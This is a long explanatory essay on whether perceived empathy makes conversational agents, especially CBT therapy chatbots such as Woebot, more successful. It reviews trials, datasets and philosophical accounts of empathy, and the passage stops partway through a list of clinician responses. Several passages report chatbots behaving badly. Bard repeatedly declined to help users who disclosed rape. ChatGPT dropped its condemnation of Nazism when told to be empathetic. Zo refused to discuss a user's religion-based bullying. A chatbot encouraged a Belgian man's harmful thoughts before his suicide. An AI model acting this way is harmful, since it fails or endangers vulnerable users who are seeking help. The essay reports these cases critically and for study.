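# Perceived empathy and the success of conversational agents, with behavioural therapy as the leading case

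## What the claim says and where it comes from

Conversational agents are programs that talk with people in text or speech. Older agents follow scripts, choosing from replies that a designer wrote in advance. Newer ones use large language models to compose each reply. People use them to find information and get work done, and one in ten US adults say they use chatbots for emotional support. That figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults.

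A few agents deliver treatment. Woebot, a much-cited example, was a chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in short daily conversations. CBT is a behavioural therapy, so it changes what people do through exercises and practice, but it also works on their thoughts. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a randomised trial in which participants used Woebot for eight weeks, reports that the app has since left the market. Designers of such agents often assume that the software works better when users feel understood by it, and that this matters most in therapy.

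Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) state the assumption near the end of *Empathic Conversations*, a paper presenting a dataset for training empathetic software. In a list of possible applications, they write that developing agents that users perceive as empathetic "will lead to more successful interactions". They give the example that "expressing empathy is crucial for behavioral therapy agents", and add that it is critical to understand empathy "in a relational framework", meaning as something that arises between two parties.

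That sentence makes three different kinds of assertion. "Will lead to" is a causal prediction about what users of any conversational agent perceive. "Crucial" is a claim of necessity about what an agent expresses, and it covers therapy agents only. Expressed and perceived empathy can differ, since users can find an agent's effusive sympathy hollow or feel well understood by a terse agent. The remark about a relational framework is advice on how to define empathy, not a prediction. Evidence for any one of these assertions would not support the others.

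### What the assertions rested on

The nearest citation for the claim about success is in the next item of the same list. Omitaomu and colleagues write that agents that display certain personality traits are more likely to come across as empathetic "and hence more successful in their interactions". They cite *Associations between Medical Student Empathy and Personality* (Costa, Alves and colleagues, 2014), which studied 472 first-year students at three Portuguese medical schools. The students filled in two questionnaires, one on their personality and one on their empathy towards patients. Those who scored higher on agreeableness and on openness to experience also tended to rate themselves as more empathetic, though the correlations were modest (0.31 and 0.22).

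Costa and colleagues surveyed the students in their first weeks of medical school. No patients took part, and the study measured neither conversations nor their results. Success appears only as background, in the abstract's opening statement that more empathetic physicians tend to have more satisfied patients, better adherence to treatment and better health, which comes from earlier work. Costa and colleagues name self-report as the study's main limitation, since a student's opinion of her own empathy may differ from what an observer would see when she talks with a patient. The "hence" in the 2022 paper therefore relies on two inferences that the cited data don't cover, first from students who think themselves empathetic to software that other people find empathetic, and then from such software to success.

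Omitaomu and colleagues cite *Empathy in medical students as related to specialty interest, personality* (Hojat, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2005) to say which traits would help an agent. In that study, 422 first-year medical students completed the same kind of empathy questionnaire, and higher scores were associated with more sociability and less hostility. This finding is also about how people describe themselves.

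The assertion about therapy agents has a more relevant source. In their introduction, Omitaomu and colleagues call empathy critical for clinical agents, such as automated therapy for "self-destructive and unhealthy behaviors", and cite the first randomised trial of Woebot. That trial fits the description only loosely. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, recruited students who reported symptoms of depression and anxiety, and compared two weeks of Woebot with an ebook. Woebot sent empathic replies ("I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely"), but these were one of six features that its makers had built in to imitate the way a therapist works. The others included goal setting, regular check-ins and weekly mood charts. Depression scores fell in the Woebot group, but the ebook contained no CBT, so Fitzpatrick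 and colleagues could not separate the effect of conversation from that of the CBT material, let alone isolate the effect of the empathic replies. A trial like this can show that an agent with empathic replies helps, but showing that the replies are crucial would require a comparison with a version of Woebot that lacks them.

The relational framework comes from *Towards a relational conceptualization of empathy* (van Dijke, van Nistelrooij and colleagues, 2020), a conceptual article in a nursing journal. It concerns human carers and their patients, and does not cover or test software.

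In the data that Omitaomu and colleagues collected themselves, pairs of crowd workers read a distressing news article, chatted about it and then rated each other's empathy. Both parties were human, and nobody recorded whether a conversation succeeded at anything. The workers were also empathising with the victims in the news story, whereas a therapy user hopes for empathy with herself. Someone who speaks movingly about strangers in a tanker explosion may still listen poorly to the person in front of him.

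The assumption may still be true, and no one would expect a list of applications at the end of a dataset paper to prove it. The sentence is useful because it briefly states a view many designers would agree with, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### The terms, with one example

Suppose a user called Hanna has been low for some weeks and uses a therapy agent. On Monday she agrees with the agent to take a twenty-minute walk on Wednesday. On Thursday the agent checks in, and Hanna writes that she was exhausted and stayed in bed. The agent might answer neutrally: "Thanks for telling me. Which day would suit you for the next walk?" Or it might answer with empathy: "It sounds as if you had nothing left yesterday, and I'm sorry it was such a hard day. Which day would suit you for the next walk?" Both replies end with the same question, so any difference in what Hanna does next comes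 from the words before it.

| Term | Meaning | In Hanna's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed empathy | What the agent says or does to show that it understands or cares, as a reader of the transcript would judge it | A reader marks the second reply as empathic and the first as neutral |
| Perceived empathy | How far the user feels understood and cared for by the agent, by her own report | Hanna gives "it understood me" six points out of seven |
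| Cognitive empathy | Understanding what another person thinks or feels | "You had nothing left" picks out exhaustion, not laziness, as the reason |
| Affective empathy | Sharing or responding to another person's feeling with a feeling of one's own | "I'm sorry it was such a hard day" presents a feeling in answer to hers |
| Behavioural therapy | Treatment that changes what people do through exercises and practice; here it includes CBT | The agreed walk |
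| Working alliance | The bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks | Hanna trusts the agent and agrees that walks are worth trying |
| Engagement | How much, how long and how actively a person uses the agent | She answers the next three check-ins |
| Outcome | The change the agent is for | Her depression score is lower two months later |

Writers on empathy draw these distinctions differently. Costa and colleagues count telling the patient what one has understood as part of cognitive empathy. Van Dijke and colleagues list the expression of empathy as its own component, alongside the ability and the experience. Keeping expression separate suits software better, because a transcript contains only the expression. When Hanna reads "I'm sorry", she can say whether she feels understood, but not whether any understanding or feeling lies behind the words.

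The working alliance is closely related to perceived empathy. Psychotherapy researchers often measure it with the Working Alliance Inventory, whose short form (WAI-SR) yields a total score and separate scores for goals, tasks and bond. They have also given it to users of software, for instance to Woebot's users in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. A user who reports that the agent cares about her is describing both its empathy and their bond, so if a study finds that empathy and bond scores rise together, part of that agreement comes from the wording of the questions.

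### What could "successful" mean?

Omitaomu and colleagues do not define a successful interaction, and "successful" can mean at least five things. Hanna may find the conversation pleasant. She may disclose more, for example by telling the agent that she has hardly left the house for a week. She may keep using it for longer, or follow its advice and take the walk. Her symptoms may also ease.

If success just means a pleasant conversation, the claim is close to trivial. People who feel understood will usually say they liked the chat, since both answers reflect the same good impression. A pleasant conversation might even be most of what the owner of a hotel-booking agent wants. A therapy agent has to meet a harder standard because the treatment is meant to help Hanna get better, and she could have a pleasant chat every evening and still stay in bed every day.

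The middle readings are harder to interpret than they look. More disclosure helps if the agent can use what it learns, for example by proposing a shorter walk. If it can't, Hanna has only given away more about herself. Longer use is ambiguous because some people stop when the agent bores them and some when they have recovered, while others come back daily because nothing has improved. Following advice is nearer to the goal, but how much it helps depends on how good the advice is.

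In the Woebot trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction, counted check-ins with the bot and measured symptoms with standard questionnaires. Because the usage data were anonymous, the researchers could not match check-ins to individual participants, so they could not tell whether those who talked to Woebot more also improved more.

### The chain from a kind reply to a better outcome

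The usual account of how perceived empathy would improve the outcome of therapy has five links: the agent expresses empathy, the user perceives it, a bond forms, the user stays engaged, and the user gets better. Hanna's skipped walk gives a concrete condition for each link.

The agent must first produce a reply that fits. "I'm sorry it was such a hard day" suits a message about exhaustion, but it would be inappropriate if Hanna had skipped the walk because a friend dropped in with cake. A scripted agent needs a branch for each case, and a language model has to interpret the situation correctly.

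Hanna must then take the reply as empathy. She could just as easily read it as a stock phrase or as pity, and knowing that a machine wrote it might change how she reads it. The only way to find out how she took it is to ask her.

Perceived empathy has to lead to a bond. A bond is a lasting attitude towards the agent, so one warm sentence on a Thursday isn't enough. The warmth must recur, and Hanna must credit it to the agent. The alliance also includes agreement on goals and tasks, and Hanna could like the agent very much but still think that walks are pointless.

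The bond has to bring her back on Friday when she would otherwise have stopped using the app, and her engagement has to be useful. Most logs record opening the app to chat as use, but the therapy consists of choosing a new day for the walk and then going.

The last condition is that the exercises must work, which has little to do with empathy. If walks don't improve Hanna's mood, a strong bond and perfect attendance will only lead her to take more walks.

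A little arithmetic shows why a chain like this can hold at every link and still deliver little. Suppose that moving any one quantity by one standard deviation moves the next by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect in psychology. There are four such steps between expressed empathy and outcome. If the chain is the only route and the effects are linear, the total effect is their product:

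0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

The 0.5 is an invented figure, chosen to be generous. Even with that figure, a trial that randomly assigned half its users to the empathic version and half to the neutral one would need about 2,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in outcome. The Woebot trial had 70. Fitzpatrick and colleagues wrote that this was too few for a formal mediator analysis, which tests whether an effect runs through an intermediate step such as engagement. So a small trial that finds no difference in symptoms does not refute the chain. A large effect on how understood people feel is also weak evidence that they recover.

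A correlation between perceived empathy and outcome could also arise without the chain. Hanna might start to feel better for some other reason and, because she is in a better mood, rate the agent as more empathetic. Or she might give high marks to everything, including her own progress. Studies that survey users once cannot rule out either possibility. Experiments that change only the agent's replies can, if they follow people long enough to see an outcome.

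Calling expressed empathy "crucial" is a stronger claim still. Even if every link held, an agent might get the same result in other ways. The neutral reply also invites Hanna to choose a new day, and reminders, a well-chosen exercise or curiosity might get her out of the door. If expressed empathy is crucial, these alternatives mostly fail without it. Testing that means building a competent agent that doesn't express empathy and seeing how its users fare.

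There is another difficulty at the start. The chain begins with something the agent does and treats Hanna as the receiver, but the empathic reply was possible only because she had written that she was exhausted. If she had typed only "didn't go", the agent would have had to guess what to be sorry for.

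## Empathy as a relation between two parties

Hanna supplied the material for the agent's kind reply when she wrote that she had been exhausted. Van Dijke and colleagues, whose 2020 article Omitaomu and colleagues cite for their relational framework, argue that in empathy between people, too, the person who receives it helps to make it. They write about nurses, chaplains and therapists, and draw on care ethics and phenomenology. Care ethics puts relationships at the centre of morality, ahead of personal virtues or skills. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience as the person who has it lives it.

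They criticise the habit of defining empathy by what goes on in one person. Whether such a definition treats empathy as an ability, an experience or the expression of that experience, a researcher could study empathy by examining the carer and hardly looking at the patient.

### What goes wrong with one-person definitions

Van Dijke and colleagues object that such definitions put the whole burden on the carer. How well a nurse understands a patient also depends on what the patient can and will show her, how the two get along and whether the hospital supports that kind of attention. They expect a nurse who regards empathy as purely her own skill to take every failure as her own and become frustrated and distressed.

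This objection is stronger against a careless use of the definition than against the definition itself. Someone can hold that empathy is an ability and still accept that it needs a cooperative patient, just as a translator has her skill even when she can't use it on an illegible page.

Putting oneself in another's shoes, a common description of empathy, can lead to projection. A nurse who does this may learn only how she herself would feel in the patient's situation. A diagnosis that devastates one patient may relieve another because it finally explains the symptoms and opens the way to treatment. A nurse who dreads the illness could imagine it vividly, feel real sorrow and console the relieved patient for a grief he doesn't have. She couldn't detect the mistake from her side of the conversation alone.

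Definitions of empathy that consider only one person also leave out the difference in power between carer and patient. Patients depend on their carers, and they can find empathy patronising or intrusive when a carer touches on a feeling they aren't ready to share, when the two have not yet built trust, or when the carer stays distant and discloses little of herself. Patients may then feel anxious and out of control, even if the carer understood them correctly. If Hanna's agent had told her on the first morning that she sounded lonely, the remark might have driven her away even if it was correct.

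One obvious solution is to let the patient check the carer's understanding. The psychologist Barrett-Lennard described empathy as a process in which the carer expresses her understanding, and the patient takes it in and either recognises it as accurate or rejects it. This would catch the nurse's mistake, because the relieved patient could tell her she was wrong. Van Dijke and colleagues consider this progress, but they object that the patient can still only accept or reject the carer's interpretation. Their own four theses give the patient a larger part.

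### The receiver helps to make it

They call empathy a co-creative practice, and illustrate this with an interview from their own research. A healthcare chaplain recalled a client who had moved from a large, beautiful house into a small studio in a rehabilitation centre. He asked her to imagine the same thing happening to her. Then he pointed round the room and said that the whole space was smaller than his old study, and that one shelf would now be his cellar. As the chaplain told the story, she noticed that it was moving the interviewer too. The client did much of the imagining in this exchange, and the chaplain followed him.

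Zaki and colleagues found in 2008 that people empathise more accurately with those who express themselves strongly, which fits the view of empathy as a relation between two parties. The finding is uncomfortable for health care, because patients who have aphasia, have withdrawn or distrust their carer show her few signs of what they think and feel. She can still feel for their situation, but she cannot know what it means to them.

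Nel Noddings, a founder of care ethics, almost reverses the usual roles in empathy. *Engaging otherness* (van Dijke, van Nistelrooij et al., 2023) describes her concept of engrossment, which combines open, non-judgmental attention with feeling what the other feels. The carer lets herself be "invaded", in Noddings's word, by what the patient tells her, rather than reaching into the patient's mind. Noddings gives the example of a colleague she had thought little of until he told her a touching story and she seemed to see the scene through his eyes as well as her own.

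A conversational agent can do the inviting part of this by asking Hanna what happened on Wednesday, reflecting her answer back and letting her correct it. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which veterans reported more symptoms of conditions such as post-traumatic stress to an agent that could build rapport than on an anonymous checklist.

Their own tests show how an agent can refuse its part in the relation. They typed "I was raped" five times into Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and each time it declined to help, usually saying that it was only a language model. Across the models they tested, the replies displayed empathy fluently but did poorly at interpreting and exploring what the user had been through, and people did better at both. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date. The distinction between displaying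 empathy and exploring the user's experience still matters, because a warm reply can leave the user no opening to say more. If Hanna types only "didn't go", a question is a better reply than condolences on the relational account.

### Whose feeling it is

Early theorists accepted projection as part of empathy. The German word *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", appeared in 1873 in writing about art, where it meant projecting one's own feelings into a painting or sculpture. The philosopher and psychologist Lipps applied the word to understanding other people, and held that we can empathise only with states we have experienced ourselves.

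The phenomenologist Edith Stein (1891–1942) rejected this. For her, empathy is directed at another person's experience, recognised as theirs. She called it "primordial as present experience though non-primordial in content". When I see the grief in your face, I am having the experience of seeing it now, but the grief is yours and I don't live through it first-hand. Carl Rogers, the psychologist who developed client-centred therapy, set the same condition for the therapist, who senses the client's pain "as if" it were her own while knowing that it isn't.

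Van Dijke and colleagues base their second thesis on the idea that empathy is an experience oriented towards the other person, which lets them distinguish it from similar experiences. Someone who starts laughing because everyone else in the room is laughing has taken on their mood without noticing that it came from them. A nurse who becomes upset on her own account at a patient's suffering is in personal distress. Neither is attending to the other person, and the nurse who consoled the relieved patient went wrong in the same way.

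An agent has no past illness to project onto Hanna, but it can still make the nurse's mistake. A language model learns from what people usually write, so it may respond to a diagnosis with sorrow even when the patient is relieved. Barrett-Lennard's check is therefore as useful for software as for nurses.

Telling self from other also requires a self, so it is doubtful whether the concept applies to conversational agents. A scripted agent such as Woebot has nothing that could count as a self. Language models are a less clear case. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns of internal activity that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one experiment they generated dialogues in which a human and an assistant had different, randomly chosen emotions, and measured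 the model's activity on each speaker's turns. The model represented the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion with two sets of patterns that had almost nothing in common.

So the model represents whose feeling is whose, which is part of what Stein and Rogers require, but it does this for any two speakers. The pattern for a sad human on the human's turn closely resembled the pattern for a sad assistant on the assistant's turn, and relabelling the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same result. A novelist keeps her characters' moods apart in a similar way, so the distinction doesn't establish that either speaker's feelings are the model's own.

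### Each party changes the other

The third thesis describes empathy as a process in which both people's experiences shift. In a study that van Dijke and colleagues cite, a client remembered seeing her therapist's eyes fill with tears as she talked about something intense. They both cried, and the client came to see the therapist as "really human". Freedberg, who writes on empathy in social work, concludes that letting oneself be affected, and showing it, matters as much as understanding the client's feelings accurately.

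Influence also runs the other way. A woman in another study described a relative who could put all her confused emotions in order. The philosopher Ratcliffe gives the example of a parent who finds a bedtime story boring until sharing the child's pleasure in it changes how the book seems to him. These changes happen over time, so asking the patient to mark a single reply as accurate or inaccurate would not capture them.

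An agent might change Hanna. If she thinks she stayed in bed out of laziness and the agent describes a day on which she had no energy left, she may come to see the day differently. CBT does something close to this with thoughts.

Whether Hanna can change the agent is disputed. In a weak sense she changes it with every message, since her words determine what comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues found a stronger effect, on patterns of activity inside the model. When they raised the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain from a safe amount to a dangerous one, the model's pattern for "afraid" grew more active. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the study, describes a user who writes that everything is terrible. The pattern for "loving" becomes active before the reply begins and stays active during it. When the researchers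 artificially strengthened or weakened these patterns, the model's stated preferences and behaviour changed.

The researchers call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they do not imply felt experience. They also found that the patterns were mostly local, tied to the emotion relevant to the next stretch of text, and found no lasting emotional state of the assistant. The chaplain still had her client's little room in mind when she spoke to the interviewer, whereas the model keeps nothing about Hanna's bad day after the conversation unless the software around it saves a note. A language model can be affected in the sense that a user's distress alters its internal processing and thereby its conduct, but nothing in these experiments shows that the distress matters to it or stays with it.

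### A relationship and the institution around it

On this account, empathy is a quality of relationships. Trust, shared background and time make it easier. One man, asked who was most empathetic towards him, chose people close to him who had known him long enough to "see through my eyes". In a study of hospice care, patients and nurses gradually developed empathy for each other. The nurses told the patients a little about their own lives, and the patients felt special and valued because they could care about their nurses in turn. Van Dijke and colleagues add that nobody should require this of patients, since the purpose of the relationship is still the patient's good.

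Memory is the part of this relation that engineers can build. In *Empathy by Design*, Howcroft and Blake (2025) point out that users have to explain themselves again to a chatbot with no long-term memory, and they propose software that stores personal details and retrieves them when they become relevant. Hanna's agent could then recall in March that mornings were hard for her in January. Howcroft and Blake treat this continuity as a design target, whereas others think only humans can offer it. Experiments would need to test whether users rate such an agent as more empathic.

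Reciprocity is harder to transfer to software. When asked whether it felt lonely, Google Assistant would answer "sometimes but I get through it", which Cuadra and colleagues quote as an example of software eliciting empathy. Landes and Everett argue in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It* that a person's empathy towards a machine is genuine, just as people really cry over robots in films. But the hospice nurses were telling the truth about their lives, and Google Assistant's hard-coded answer only imitates that, because the software has no life to report on.

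Van Dijke and colleagues also place relationships inside institutions. They cite researchers who found low empathy among hospital nurses and attributed it partly to a lack of support from colleagues. A conversational agent's institution is the company that runs it, which can restrict what the agent discusses. Microsoft designed its chatbot Zo to avoid controversial subjects. Zo responded with sympathy and a question when a user wrote of being bullied, but when a user wrote of being bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Companies can also end the relationship. Woebot's makers retired their consumer app on 30 June 2025. Howcroft and Blake report that the company cited the cost and uncertainty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration.

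### How far this supports the claim about agents

The relational account gives a reason to ask users, as well as readers of transcripts, whether an agent showed empathy. It also makes the user's own contribution part of the explanation, which adds another way for perceived empathy and recovery to be correlated even if the agent's empathy had no effect on recovery. Users who write openly may get replies that fit them better and so feel better understood, and they may also recover faster for other reasons.

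A conceptual argument about human carers is not evidence that empathy from an agent leads to any kind of success. The interview fragments illustrate the theses, but they come mostly from people describing empathy that went well, and van Dijke and colleagues do not compare outcomes for patients with more and less empathic carers. Other researchers have found that therapists' empathy correlates with how their clients fare, but they studied human therapists.

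"Relational" also has more than one meaning. Stein's thesis is that empathy is directed at another person, which a single mind can do. Calcagno's encyclopedia entry, *Empathy in Edith Stein (1891–1942)*, describes it as a distinct kind of mental act that gives access to another's experience. In *A transdisciplinary framework for empathy research*, the neuroscientist and social-work researcher Irish (2026) builds on Stein to treat empathy as neutral perception that runs through stages in one person, from bodily mirroring to appraisal, with no intention to help. A reader can thus accept everything van Dijke and colleagues take from Stein and still reject co-creation, the claim that two people produce empathy together. That claim rests on the chaplain, the tearful therapist and similar cases, and on whether the reader finds it an apt description of them.

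### Is an agent's empathy real?

Someone who does accept the whole account may still doubt that agents can have empathy, as many critics of empathic software do. Cuadra and colleagues start from Sober and Wilson's definition, in which person A empathises with person B's emotion if and only if B feels it, A believes that B feels it, and this causes A to feel it for B. For agents, they change the last condition so that the user's emotion causes the agent only to project the feeling. (By "project" they mean display, not the nurse's mistake.) They also refuse to write that agents "express" empathy, because to express something is to get it out, and they hold that the output was never inside the agent.

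They say they leave aside whether machines can feel, but the verb they chose nearly decides the question. At the same time, their definition allows the agent to believe that the user is sad, which overstates what a scripted bot does when it matches keywords.

The researchers' practical worry is that a chatbot can display empathy toward anything. In one test, ChatGPT received a message from a self-described Nazi who saw no point in his life. By default, its reply condemned Nazism. When the researchers instructed it to be empathetic, it no longer did.

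*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* (Kreitmair, 2025) bases its argument on recognition rather than feeling. Recognition, a term from Hegel, means taking someone as a person whose reasons count. It must be voluntary and mutual, and it requires consciousness. Kreitmair finds none of this in Linda, Hippocratic AI's voice agent for follow-up calls to heart patients, and writes that Linda "expresses empathy as much as a refrigerator expresses remorse". In a demonstration call, Linda asks a patient, played by an actor, what breed his dog is, while a caption describes her as getting to know him.

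Some patients prefer chatbots because they fear a therapist's judgement. Kreitmair answers that acceptance has value only when it comes from someone who could have disapproved, and that a shortage of clinicians does not make an inadequate encounter good. The argument allows for chatbots that book appointments or answer factual questions without a human face or name. Kreitmair is defending a standard for good care, however, and explicitly denies that results could show an encounter to be good, so the argument does not address whether Hanna will recover.

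Later essays also argue that simulated empathy deceives users. Ajeesh and Joseph (2025) argue in the opinion article *The compassion illusion* that users mistake the detection of an emotion for resonance with it, and so feel understood by something indifferent. Fernandes (2026), in *Empathy-Simulating Chatbots*, warns of the same risk in mental health care and cites the case of a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged his most harmful thoughts.

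Empathy that isn't real doesn't necessarily deceive, because a user can know that no one is feeling anything and still welcome the words. Participants in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* knew that they were talking to software, but they reacted differently. One called the mimicked empathy annoying, while another felt that the bot was trying to be understanding.

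The main reply to the critics is that they define empathy more strictly than medicine does. Hospitals have long distrusted shared feeling because it might cloud a clinician's judgement. According to Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, without sharing those feelings. They argue that AI systems "can plausibly meet empathic criteria" under this definition. This is a position rather than a finding, since the paper is the protocol for a review they have not yet completed. One of their listed affiliations is an AI company, BLUESKEYE AI.

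The medical definition of empathy is harder for AI to meet than it looks, because a standard version by the medical-empathy researcher Hojat, quoted in van Dijke and colleagues' later article, adds an intention to help. Howcroft and Blake concede that AI systems have no such conscious intentions, but maintain that software can model a person's perspective without experiencing anything. Kreitmair denies even this, arguing that taking a perspective means imagining it and that imagination depends on consciousness. The two sides therefore disagree about what it means to understand someone, and more measurements of chatbots would not settle that.

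The relational account tends to support the critics. On this account, empathy involves mutual influence and requires the empathiser to have a strong sense of self, and the best examples depend on the carer being visibly moved by the patient. Van Dijke and colleagues also report the worry that medical training reduces empathy to a communication strategy, which is the kind of empathy an agent can most easily achieve.

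But their premises can also support the other side. If empathy belongs to an interaction, what happens inside the agent might matter less than what passes between it and the user. *SENSE-7* (2025), which presents a dataset for measuring how users perceive empathy in AI, takes this view and emphasises empathy's relational and social role over psychological traits. The account doesn't require full reciprocity either, since patients owe their nurses no empathy. And the client whose therapist cried saw only the tears, not the feelings behind them. But the tears were good evidence of those feelings because they came from a person, and no sentence on Hanna's screen can be evidence of that kind.

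A designer who accepts the medical definition but worries about deception could remove "I'm sorry it was such a hard day" from the agent's reply to Hanna and keep the guess that she had nothing left, which she can confirm or correct whether a person or a program wrote it. Some users make a similar distinction when they describe their agents in interviews, saying they feel understood but find care lacking.

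## What makes users perceive empathy in an agent

The speaker, the person spoken to, and someone who reads the transcript later can each judge the empathy in a conversation. Omitaomu and colleagues collected all three judgements for the same 500 conversations between crowd workers, and the judgements agreed only weakly. This matters for agents because designers mostly work from transcripts, while the claim that empathy helps agents succeed is about the empathy users perceive.

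### Three ratings of the same conversation

Before each chat, both workers reported how much concern and distress the news article had caused them, and afterwards they rated each other from 1 to 7. Three crowd workers then labelled each of the 5,821 messages for empathy. Nearly all the labellers had taken no part in the chat they were judging.

Self-reported empathy correlated with the partner's rating at 0.125 for the person who opened the conversation and at 0.35 for the other person. If the two ratings were unrelated, then when comparing speakers from two randomly chosen conversations, the one who reported more empathy would also get the higher rating from their partner half the time. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, this rises to about 54% at a correlation of 0.125 and about 61% at 0.35.

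Some of this disagreement comes from how empathy was measured. The workers reported their feelings about the people in the article before the chat, whereas their partners could judge only what came through in it. Most partners also gave high scores, and correlations shrink when scores vary little. Still, the result fits earlier research, which Omitaomu and colleagues cite, showing that people don't know how they come across.

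An agent cannot usefully report its own empathy. When Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, asked Meta's chatbot BlenderBot3 whether it was empathetic, it replied that of course it was. The remaining sources are the user, who reports perceived empathy, and the outside reader, who judges expressed empathy. In the conversations between crowd workers, these two ratings correlated at 0.13. Outside readers' ratings would therefore have been little better than chance for guessing which of two speakers a partner found more empathic.

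The outside readers also disagreed among themselves. Their agreement on empathy was 0.274 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This was the lowest of the four qualities they labelled; agreement on whether a message was emotionally positive or negative was 0.442. Noisy labels weaken correlations, so the true link between expressed and perceived empathy is probably stronger than 0.13. A standard correction for noise in one of the two measures, dividing by the square root of its reliability, raises the figure only to about 0.25. Omitaomu and colleagues could raise the agreement above 0.7 by filtering the ratings and calculating alpha differently, but they call this "alpha hacking".

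Of the simple text features they checked, pronoun use correlated most strongly with the partner's rating (0.468), and word count hardly correlated at all (0.074). They connect the pronoun result to moments when a worker related the article to her own life. An agent can't honestly do the same. Concannon and Tomalin use the term "credibility fallacy" for a claim of experience that the listener knows to be false, such as when a chatbot recommends chamomile tea because it helps the chatbot sleep. They expect such claims to reduce perceived empathy, as happens between people.

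The dataset could also have tested the advice to give agents certain personality traits, but its results are unclear. According to the paper's text, extroversion and agreeableness raise a partner's rating, but in its results table, openness and conscientiousness are marked instead.

### What users reward and punish

People may respond differently to software than to other people, and *SENSE-7* collected ratings from users of agents. It randomly assigned staff at a large technology company to one of four agents built on language models from 2023. Over about four weeks, participants used their agent whenever they wanted help, for at least five conversations. After each conversation, they rated every reply for empathy, then the conversation as a whole. The analysis covers 695 conversations by 109 people. About 44% were information tasks such as writing, 30% were about personal issues and the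 rest were about problems at work.

The researchers developed seven dimensions of empathy from earlier scales and theories. They defined each by what a user can observe, so the definitions don't depend on whether the agent feels anything. The complaints in the table come from the participants.

| Dimension | What the user judges | A conversation that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Does it recognise my feelings? | A user overwhelmed by seven productivity tips got an apology and three more tips |
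| Cognitive understanding | Does it grasp my perspective and goals? | A user had to press four times for a detailed plan to get fit for a backpacking trip |
| Response appropriateness | Does it adapt, and advise only when advice fits? | A user upset about a boss got a solution at once, and then the same solution again |
| Prosocial expression | Does it show concern and a wish to help? | A user heartbroken about suing a sister read that the agent could not help |
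| Interest | Is it curious about my experience? | A user with a troubled friendship got five solutions and no questions |
| Contextual understanding | Does it consider my circumstances? | A user who described sadness and possible depression got generic suggestions |
| Relational continuity | Does it remember and use what I said? | A user who wanted a short blurb got five paragraphs, objected, and got five more |

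At the end of the study, participants ranked cognitive understanding as the top dimension, followed by response appropriateness and affective understanding. One explained that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Another had imagined empathy as lines like "I am so sorry", but came to want an agent that could tell when to ask, when to comfort and when to advise. By that ranking, guessing that Hanna had nothing left helps her more than apologising for her hard day. The order could well change in therapy, though, since some participants said that recognising feelings mattered most when the problem was personal.

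One bad reply could lower a user's rating of the whole conversation. Conversations in which the user marked any reply as poor on any dimension were rated 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after controlling for the agent, the topic and the person. This is a large difference, more than one standard deviation (d = 1.14). Some of it may come from the method, because participants rated the replies and the whole conversation in one sitting, and the same annoyance could lower both ratings. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer (11.7 turns against 9.5), so they may have been about harder problems.

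Many of the poor marks came from expectations that the user had never voiced. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning a leadership style, and got advice on adopting a child. The same participant marked the agent down for not offering videos, but hadn't asked for any. Referring back to earlier messages worked in the agent's favour. One participant, worried about a dog, mentioned cutting its walks short and felt "heard" when the agent brought this up later.

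An outside reader cannot see a wish that the user does not express. *SENSE-7* had GPT-4o, a language model, predict the users' ratings from the transcripts and the seven definitions. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.37. They matched the exact level on the five-point scale 49% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common level.

Designers can still deliberately influence how empathetic an agent seems. One of the four agents was GPT-4 with added instructions based on the seven dimensions, and users rated it 0.35 points higher than plain GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned users to agents, so the instructions probably caused the difference. Longer replies did not lead to higher ratings.

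In *SENSE-7*, users' ratings of empathy correlated at 0.62 with their sense that the task had succeeded, and at 0.60 with their willingness to use the agent again. These correlations don't establish that perceived empathy makes interactions successful, because users gave all the ratings in one questionnaire and may have felt understood because the agent solved their problem.

### From Hanna's message to an empathic reply

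General instructions leave the definition of an empathic reply to the language model, while Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, specify it in more detail. They built a WhatsApp coach that encourages people to exercise, with messages written by GPT-4o. Its clinical empathy module finds the places in a message where a clinician would respond to a feeling or a judgement, and responds as clinicians usually do. The module's account of how clinicians respond comes from a study by Rey Velasco and colleagues, in which healthcare professionals replied to sentences from patients in a healthy-living programme.

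The module first looks for "empathy opportunities", cues that invite an empathic response. It sorts them into eight types, plus a ninth category for everything else. The types depend on whether the user expresses a feeling, judges a person or evaluates a thing, whether this is positive or negative, and whether it is open or implied. For example, "I am sad" is an open negative feeling, and "I could have done better" is an implied negative judgement. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, takes a sentence with its surrounding paragraph and outputs the three most likely types. Li and colleagues tuned it on 202 labelled sentences from ten patient messages, and the three types included the right one 85% of the time.

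Hanna wrote that she was exhausted and stayed in bed. Suppose the classifier finds an implied negative feeling in this and, because she had agreed to go for a walk, an implied negative judgement of herself. The module then looks up how clinicians responded to these two types. The counts add up to 87 responses:

- 29 asked about the programme, along the lines of "Would you like us to review your goals together?"
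- 18 expressed acceptance or praise.
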